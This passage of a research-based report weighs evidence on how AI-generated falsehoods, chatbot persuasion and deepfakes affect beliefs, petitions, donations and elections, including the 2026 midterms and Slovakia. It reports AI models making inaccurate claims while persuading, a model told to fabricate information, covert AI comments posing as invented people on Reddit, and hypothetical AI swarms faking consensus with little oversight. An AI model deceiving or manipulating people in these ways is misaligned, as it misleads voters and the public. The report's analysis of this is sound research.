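Hearing the case for the theory had much less effect. Willingness to share a supportive post rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude and 8.5 points with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. There was no clear change with Gemini, and willingness fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

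If that is right, people persuaded by AI may pass on less than their change in belief suggests, which would limit spillovers. But with only about 160 people for each model and direction, the data for Claude are compatible with a rise of nearly 18 points. The study also measured intentions about an imaginary post, because the researchers did not want to put more conspiracy theories online.

### Falsehood and persuasiveness

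Larger experiments have tested AI persuasion on ordinary political questions, where the models were not promoting a particular falsehood but often got facts wrong.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran their experiments from December 2024 to May 2025, testing 19 AI models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom across 707 political issues. In a direct comparison of leading models, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

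In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with those whose chatbot supported the opponent.

| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Rise in the share who said they would vote for that candidate |
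|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

*Results from Lin and colleagues. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the chatbots' standard instructions.*

Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on voters' attitudes remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and the vote figures reflect stated voting intentions rather than actual votes.

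In both studies, much of the models' persuasive effect came from facts, or from claims that sounded like facts. When the pro-Poilievre chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence, support for him rose 2.5 points from before the conversation to after it, instead of 7.2. In the British experiments, models told to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

Instructing models to provide information also made the most persuasive ones less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate. Nature Asia reports that in Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

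This does not show that the errors caused the persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. Across their experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, but a larger number of false claims did not add to it. A model seems to make more mistakes when it tries to include more facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Someone with a weak case therefore seems able to invent evidence without becoming much less persuasive, at least until somebody corrects it.

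The same study compared AI with people in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI models changed opinions more than ordinary participants, professional canvassers and elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions. The models' 4.6-point lead over the debaters seems to have come mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

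This lead matters mainly to campaigns that would otherwise have hired skilled persuaders, because most people would never have had a long private argument with a champion debater.

After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured real acts as well as opinions. Most of the 14,779 British adults recruited talked to an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, such as one against nuclear weapons or in favour of protecting trees. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page.

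In September 2025, conversations with models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. People also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In March 2026, conversations with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using different strategies, raised signing by 19.7 points.

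AI conversations changed behaviour as well as attitudes, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both correlations are very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the second is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8.

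The results for particular strategies are firmer. Providing information about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. An experiment that measures only beliefs could therefore miss an effect on people who agree with a claim but have not acted on it.

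Donations followed a similar pattern. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' comparison of AI with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect.

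These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can get people to do something small straight away. They are much weaker evidence about falsehoods, because the causes were genuine and could be promoted without misleading anyone. Signing a petition during a paid survey is also far easier than refusing a vaccine that a doctor recommends. None of the experiments on false claims described here tracked what people later did at a clinic or polling station.

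### Deepfakes and warnings

Researchers studying deepfakes have paid particular attention to whether a video still influences people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a face-swapped video of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. In the second of their three experiments, run in April 2023, 275 Americans watched a version of the scene and rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

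| What people saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Real video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |

*Results from Clark and Lewandowsky. Each group had between 34 and 48 people.*

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, leaving a weak suspicion between "impossible to say" and "maybe yes". In a smaller 2022 experiment, warned viewers also thought Carter guiltier than the control group did. In September 2024, the researchers used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and 56% of the people they had warned still believed the confession because of the video.

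Even viewers who accepted that the video was fake often relied on it. In the 2022 experiment, 28 of 52 such viewers judged Carter guilty because of what he said in the video. This comparison is not randomised, though, because viewers were not randomly assigned to accept that the video was fake.

A bigger problem is that Carter does not exist. Participants knew about him only from the experiment, and some may have accepted the confession as part of the story, as a film audience accepts that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although they found no sign of it in participants' written answers.

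In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in two experiments with 1,250 British people each. A deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Warnings reduced belief in his guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did. Since the control group never encountered the accusation, a written accusation might have had the same effect.

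Evidence on whether video adds anything to text is mixed. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which 6% of people falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after a homemade audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better one made with a paid service. But the deepfakes had a modest effect on political attitudes overall, and no effect for one of the two stories.

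False warnings can also make people discount real videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a real video and told them it was a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. People given a general warning also often fail to identify which video is fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people knew that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, but only 21.6% picked only the right one.

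### Who would have the conversation

Random assignment settles one question. AI-generated falsehoods can change what people believe, and conversations can do so by a lot.

It is unclear who would have such a conversation with an AI outside a study. Participants were paid, and in the comparison with debaters and canvassers the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues consider this a critical bottleneck, because few people may choose to argue about politics with an AI for that long.

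People who talk to a chatbot outside an experiment may not react like the participants, and they could also end the conversation. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of economic misconceptions, found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

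Suppose 1,000 people finish a conversation with a chatbot that promotes a false claim about a vaccine, and the conversation raises refusal by 10 percentage points among the undecided. If all 1,000 were undecided, it causes 100 extra refusals. If 900 had already decided to refuse and sought out the chatbot because they liked what it said, it causes 10. Costello and colleagues deliberately excluded committed believers, so their results apply to the first audience and provide little evidence about the second.

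Reaching only people who already agree is not necessarily harmless, because the petition experiments changed behaviour mainly among existing supporters. Researchers could test this by randomising the invitation to talk to the chatbot instead of the conversation itself, and including people who ignored the invitation or left after one message. For ethical reasons, the chatbot would probably have to argue for something true.

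## Judging the harm of AI-generated falsehoods in real use

Experiments show that AI-generated falsehoods can change beliefs, but hardly anyone has measured their effects in ordinary use. People judge the harm either from the record of older falsehoods or from what the technology can do, and the two groups tend to reach opposite conclusions.

### The reassuring argument

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay about AI and elections, that making false content cheaper to produce changes little because it was never in short supply. People have limited attention, and most do not go looking for falsehoods. For those who do, more realistic fakes add little because a real photograph with a false caption already satisfies them. Simon and Altay also argue that changing large numbers of votes is hard by any method. As the "yet" in the title suggests, their judgement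 is about the evidence so far.

Applied to AI-generated falsehoods in general, the argument has three premises:

1. Human-made falsehoods have small measured effects on average.
2. AI-generated falsehoods work in the same way.
3. People do not encounter many more falsehoods than they did before.

If all three are true, AI has probably added little harm.

The first premise fits most experiments on social media feeds. However, these experiments measured attitudes more often than behaviour, and they could have missed effects of a few percentage points. The premise doesn't fit health scares well. In Denmark, compliance with HPV vaccination fell from about 95% to just over 30% after one documentary. Even a small average effect can cause a lot of harm when millions of people see the claim.

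The second premise is reasonable for posts and images, which people scroll past as they always have, but weaker for chatbots. Older falsehoods on social media mainly reached people who sought them out and often already agreed with them, which is one reason to expect small effects. Someone who gets a false answer to an ordinary chatbot question has not sought out a falsehood. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, cite the West Midlands police chief, who apologised in January 2026 after the force used an AI error to help justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans. The error reached people who did not want to be misled, though it may not have changed the decision, because the police had given other reasons for the ban.

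The third premise is hard to check. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, confirmed or suspected that AI was involved in 24% of the claims it checked between January 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8% a year earlier. If AI fakes replaced older kinds, the total number of fakes may not have changed. If they were added to the same number of older fakes, the total grew by about 21%. None of these figures measures exposure, because Full Fact chooses which claims to check.

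Simon and Altay's point about demand also applies less to people whose tastes a platform does not yet know. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a *Guardian* report that more than 20% of the videos YouTube showed to new users were "AI slop", or mass-produced, low-quality AI content. Slop is not necessarily false, but this suggests a large supply can reach people who did not seek it out.

The reassuring argument is therefore fairly strong for a fake political image in a crowded feed, but much weaker for false answers from chatbots.

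### The alarmed argument

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that such swarms are a cause for concern. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. These agents could join an online community and create "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many independent people hold a view. Schroeder and colleagues describe what swarms could do, but do not estimate how much they have already changed people's behaviour.

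A broader version of the argument is that AI makes falsehoods cheap, abundant and persuasive, so the harm will be large.

Falsehoods have become cheaper to make, but getting people to see them can still cost a great deal because campaigns have to pay for airtime. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 American midterm elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

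People's exposure to false posts does not necessarily rise in proportion to the number published. If AI multiplies the number of false posts by 100 and people still read 250 posts a day, their exposure depends on how many of those 250 are false. Swarms of coordinated accounts could raise that number by liking and sharing each other's posts until a platform's ranking system promoted them.

The evidence on persuasion comes mostly from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot. One exception is *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper about an experiment on the Reddit forum Change My View. A team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there, some of them from invented characters such as a trauma counsellor. According to the draft, the AI-written comments changed users' minds at three to six times the usual rate. The team decided not to publish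 the paper after the forum's moderators objected. People use the forum because they want others to challenge their opinions, so the result is a poor guide to how people react elsewhere.

Synthetic consensus could influence people without argument, since people are often swayed by what others seem to think. Earlier studies provide little evidence about this. The Russian accounts that posed as Americans in 2016 had no detectable effect on votes, but their posts mostly reached strong Republicans. A swarm of AI accounts might reach and influence undecided voters by joining their groups, provided that it stayed undetected and people paid attention to it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomise whole communities, because everyone in a group sees the same apparent majority.

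*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' worry that voters will start to doubt what is real. Fakes could cause this doubt even if everyone recognised them, but so could warnings about fakes. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch in which alarmist talk about disinformation reduced people's satisfaction with democracy. If trust falls as AI fakes spread, we will not be able to tell from the fall alone whether the fakes or the warnings caused it.

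The argument for alarm rests on real capabilities, and most existing studies could not have detected the mechanism described in its swarm version. But the argument doesn't establish how many people will encounter these falsehoods or act on them.

### Would an ordinary fake have done the same?

The harm that AI adds depends on what people would have seen without it. In the first section's invented example, a false vaccine claim raised refusal by 6 points compared with sports news, but by only 1 point compared with a different vaccine falsehood. Suppose that the claim comes in an AI-generated video and the other falsehood is a written rumour. If there is a 70% chance that viewers would otherwise have seen the rumour and a 30% chance that they would have seen sports news, the expected effect added by AI is:

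0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 points

AI adds more than this if the video also attracts a larger audience than the rumour would have.

In some cases, the added effect of a falsehood is probably close to zero. In January 2026, a fake image spread widely showing Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president, in American custody. American forces really had detained him, and real photographs were available, so people who believed the image were right that he was in custody.

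Prominent people can also spread falsehoods without AI. In a review of the 2024 American election, PolitiFact noted that Donald Trump repeatedly and falsely said that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. That October, more than half of Americans were concerned about non-citizens voting. PolitiFact treated this as a sign that the claim had worked, but a poll taken after years of such claims cannot show how many people would have been worried anyway. Because the concern was already so common, a fake video of a non-citizen voting was unlikely to introduce many Americans to the idea.

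AI may have helped scammers deceive more people, but attributing all the losses from such scams to AI would overstate its contribution. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe a fake news article, apparently made with AI, which claimed that the British financial expert Martin Lewis had been arrested for promoting a cryptocurrency platform. Some commenters seemed ready to sign up. But Lewis had sued Facebook in 2018 over scam adverts that used his name and photograph, so fraudsters were exploiting his reputation well before they had convincing AI tools.

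An ordinary fake seems a worse substitute for an AI-generated one when people are convinced by seeing or hearing something. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also cite a report that an African leader contacted the French president, Emmanuel Macron, after an AI video showed news of a coup in France. The video almost certainly caused the call, since there had been no coup. A written rumour might have prompted the same call, but the leader would probably have been quicker to dismiss it.

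### Rating the risk of 112 fakes

In Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026), Joseph O'Leary asks how many AI fakes cause harm. He and his colleagues at Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 items that Full Fact had checked. Most were videos or images about politics, such as fake announcements in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, introduced new fines and charges.

The researchers put each item through a series of tests, stopping if it failed one. They first asked whether the item was substantively false and whether acting on it could do significant harm. They then asked whether enough people believed it and whether those people were able and motivated to act on it.

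| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Acting on the claim would have no serious consequences | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Believers lacked the ability or motivation to cause harm | 6 |
| Potential to cause or contribute to specific harm | 46 |

*Results from Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues.*

The Maduro image failed the first test. A fake picture of a sports car that survived the Los Angeles fires failed the second, because believing it would not lead anyone to do anything harmful. The 46 items that passed every test included a fake image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which the researchers thought could contribute to violence against migrants.

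This is a sensible way for fact-checkers to decide what to work on. It also shows that not every fake is dangerous, since 59% of the items had little or no potential for specific harm. The 46 items could plausibly do harm, but Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say that further research would be needed to prove that any of them did.

One reason is that the ratings depend partly on earlier research. To pass, a claim had to resemble others that had caused similar harm. For gradual changes in attitudes, the researchers cite a study of how British tabloid campaigns affected Euroscepticism. Evidence about years of newspaper coverage does not establish the effect of an AI image that someone sees once.

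The researchers also judged belief partly from people's comments. Commenters are self-selected, and someone who writes "this is terrifying" may have been just as afraid of migrants the day before. The researchers did not compare commenters with similar people who had not seen the image.

The 46 harmful items also don't show what share of all AI fakes is risky. Full Fact chooses claims that are widely shared or could affect people's lives, which probably makes its sample more harmful than average. It was sure or almost sure that AI was involved in only 46 of the 112 cases, which is coincidentally also the number of harmful items.

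View counts are an even less reliable guide to harm. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for specific harm. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage at sea got 1.8 million views, but most commenters recognised it as fake. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to Reform UK got only about 2,000 views but was still discussed at Prime Minister's Questions.

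An invented calculation shows how much can happen between a view and an effect. Suppose that a fake image calling for a boycott gets 1 million views:

- Each viewer sees it twice on average, so it reaches 500,000 people.
- Of these, 200,000 live in the country where the company operates.
- 5% of them believe it, or 10,000 people.
- 1% of the believers join the boycott, or 100 people.
- Half of those would have joined anyway, so the image changes the behaviour of 50.

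An AI-generated image with a given number of views could change the behaviour of 5,000 people, or nobody. This effect on behaviour is harder to estimate than the number of views, because it requires knowing what people would have done if they hadn't seen the image.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, counted AI-made adverts throughout the 2026 campaign. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for signs of AI in the adverts they were already tracking (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). They describe the results as an undercount. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports the project's figures for October.

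| Date | AI-made adverts found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 campaign | Not stated | Under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |
| Total reported in November 2026 | Not stated | $187 million |

*Cumulative totals for each campaign. The November figure comes from Deck, the others from the Wesleyan Media Project and Rogelberg.*

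These are large sums, but campaigns spent far more on other adverts. Spending on Senate races alone approached $500 million between 8 and 27 September and was about $463 million in the following two weeks, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

The totals also do not measure false content, because they include adverts that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Other adverts showed opponents saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave.

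In November, an NPR report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), described Talarico, who won, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. Republican groups had made most of the AI adverts, and their party suffered heavy losses. Election results cannot show that the adverts failed.

| | Margin without AI adverts | Actual margin | Effect of the adverts |
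|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | Loses by 8 points | Loses by 5 points | Gains 3 points |
| Candidate B | Loses by 5 points | Loses by 5 points | None |
| Candidate C | Loses by 2 points | Loses by 5 points | Costs 3 points |
| Candidate D | Wins by 4 points | Wins by 1 point | Costs 3 points |

*Invented figures.*

Candidates A, B and C lose by the same margin, although the adverts helped A and hurt C. Candidate D wins despite the adverts. The effect of the adverts on each candidate is the difference between the margin with them and the margin without them, and nobody can observe the margin without them.

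Comparing many races does not solve the problem, because campaigns choose where to use AI. They spend most in competitive states, and over $112 million went on adverts in the Texas race in less than three weeks of September. Candidates who are behind may also be more willing to risk using AI. If so, AI adverts would be more common in races that their sponsors were going to lose anyway, which would make the adverts look less effective than they were.

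Party is another confounder. Republicans accounted for 81% of the AI adverts found by mid-October and 88% of the spending on them. Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to such adverts. In a year when Republicans did badly, almost anything done mainly by Republicans would be associated with losing.

*AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an advert made in response, in which Talarico walks past televisions showing the attacks and accuses Paxton's side of lying. Another advert carried the words "Made by humans, not AI". If the fake lost Talarico votes and his reply won them back, the result would look the same as if neither had mattered.

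The adverts probably did not have very large effects on average, since American campaign advertising rarely does. Kalla and Broockman (2017), cited by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, analysed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. But this evidence comes from earlier campaigns, and the midterm results add almost nothing to it.

A party could measure the effect by showing an AI advert in a random half of a state's media markets and an ordinary attack advert in the rest. This would also answer the question of what AI added. Suppose that the state has 20 markets, and that the change in the party's lead since the last election has a standard deviation of 4 points across them. The minimum detectable effect is then:

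2.8 × 4 × √(2 ÷ 10) = 5.0 points

Few adverts have an effect that large. With 200 markets across the country, the figure falls to 1.6 points, but parties would have to cooperate across many races. Randomising online adverts between individual voters would give more statistical power, if researchers could link the voters to surveys.

### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. It appeared during a legal ban on campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by 18% to 23%, and some commentators suggested that the fake had decided the election.

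A party's loss after a fake circulates is no better evidence of the fake's effect than a win would be. Without the recording, Progressive Slovakia might still have lost by 5 points, or by more if the recording made its supporters angry enough to vote. The people who shared the recording were probably mostly hostile to the party already, so a survey showing that listeners voted for Smer would be weak evidence that it changed their votes.

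Polls also cannot show how people would have voted without the recording. An exit poll by the agency Focus put Progressive Slovakia 1.6 points ahead, an error of 6.6 points in the margin. Respondents had already voted, so their answers would reflect any effect the recording had on their votes, and it does not explain the error. Since even a poll of people who have just voted can be this inaccurate, a gap between earlier polls and the result is weak evidence that something changed voters' minds in the last two days.

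The recording is unlikely to have decided the election, because Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To change the result, it would have had to move about 74,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, two parties with very different supporters, or keep about 148,000 Progressive Slovakia voters at home. It could still have had smaller effects, including on parties close to the threshold for entering parliament.

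In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), de Nadal and Jančárik argue that attention to the recording has obscured other causes, such as politicians who spread falsehoods themselves and voters who already distrusted institutions. Claims that the election would be rigged were circulating before the recording appeared, and someone could have repeated them without AI, using an actor or a forged document.

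Slovaks abroad who voted by post are a partial comparison group, because nearly all of them had sent their ballots before the recording appeared. But they were much more liberal than voters at home, so researchers would have to assume that, without the recording, both groups' votes would have shifted by the same amount since the previous election. Researchers have little chance of testing that assumption with only one election and one fake.

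### Natural experiments that could measure AI's effects

Researchers could learn more from events that change people's access to AI, or the rules for using it, for reasons unrelated to those people's views. All the designs below have confounders, but each would provide better evidence than election results.

#### Service outages

When a chatbot fails for several hours, its users lose access regardless of what they believe. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. Researchers could also check whether fewer false posts or scam messages appear while a service is down.

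Demand is the likely confounder in a study of chatbot outages, since services may fail because unusually many people are using them, perhaps after a major news event that also changes what people post. Users can also switch to another chatbot, which reduces the change in exposure. And an outage removes accurate answers along with false ones, so the study would measure the effect of the whole service.

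Outages are also too short to measure effects on most behaviour that matters. A four-hour outage covers about 0.6% of a month, so even a large effect of chatbots on vaccination would not show up in monthly records.

#### Changes in what models refuse

An AI company might stop its image generator from depicting real politicians. If fakes of politicians then became rarer but fakes of other subjects did not, the restriction probably caused the drop. Invisible watermarks could help researchers identify which company's tool made a fake. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found watermarks or similar labels on 36 of their 112 items, including 18 from Google's tools, four from Grok and three from OpenAI's Sora. If fakes from the company that made the change fell while fakes from others rose, that would suggest people had switched tools.

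The main confounder is that companies often tighten their rules after a scandal or before an election, when journalists and platforms are already looking harder for fakes and interest in the scandal may be about to fade anyway. Costello and colleagues' experiment showed that models differ greatly in how readily they promote conspiracy theories, but no study seems to have measured how a change in refusals affects people's behaviour outside the laboratory.

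#### Staggered launches

Companies often release a product in some countries months before others, so researchers could use a difference-in-differences study to compare changes in the early and late countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the reverse case, in which OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after action by the country's data protection authority. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing the block increased. The study provides no direct evidence about falsehoods because it measured programming, but it shows how quickly people can regain access to a service.

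Launch order is not random. Companies may start with rich, English-speaking countries or avoid places with strict regulators, and either kind of country might have changed differently even without the tool. Falsehoods also cross borders. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a BBC investigation that traced anti-immigration AI videos to fakers overseas. If people in a country with the tool make fakes for an audience in a country without it, both countries are exposed and the comparison understates the effect.

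#### Labelling rules

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political messages. The Express Tribune (2026) describes the state laws as a patchwork and largely untested. Most of these laws require a label on adverts that show a candidate doing or saying something they did not, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, but many apply only if the advert is meant to harm a candidate. Researchers could compare voters on either side of a state border, before and after one of the states introduces a rule.

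States that pass such laws may differ politically from those that do not, and they may pass them in response to a surge in fakes. Neighbouring voters in different states also choose between different Senate candidates. Compliance is another problem. More than 70% of the AI-made adverts that the Wesleyan project had found by October carried no disclaimer, though the laws did not necessarily require one. A campaign could also obey the law by replacing its AI advert with an ordinary attack advert, and the study's estimate would then include the effect of the replacement as well as that of the label.

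Babwah Brennen and colleagues tested AI labels experimentally in *AI disclaimers in political ads backfire on candidates* (2024) and reported that the labels made people think worse of the candidate who had used AI. A labelling law might therefore work mainly by discouraging campaigns from using AI, even if the labels do little to protect the people who see them.

#### The end of fact-checking on Meta's platforms

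Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025 but kept it in other countries. Researchers could use this large policy change to examine whether Americans' behaviour changed relative to that of, for example, Canadians, and whether it changed more among heavy Facebook users.

The timing makes the decision's effects hard to isolate. Meta announced it less than two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and at the same time loosened its rules on hateful speech and began to recommend more political content. A change in Americans' vaccination or political behaviour could have come from the new government's policies. Comparing heavy and light Facebook users within each country would help, but heavy users may also have reacted differently to the new government.

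The policy covers all false content, so even a convincing estimate of its effect would not isolate the effect of AI. Mantzarlis examined how the user-written notes that replaced fact-checks dealt with politicians' claims during the midterms, but that is evidence about the notes rather than voters. No study seems to have linked the end of fact-checking to what people did offline. The loss of Meta's strike system has made such research harder.
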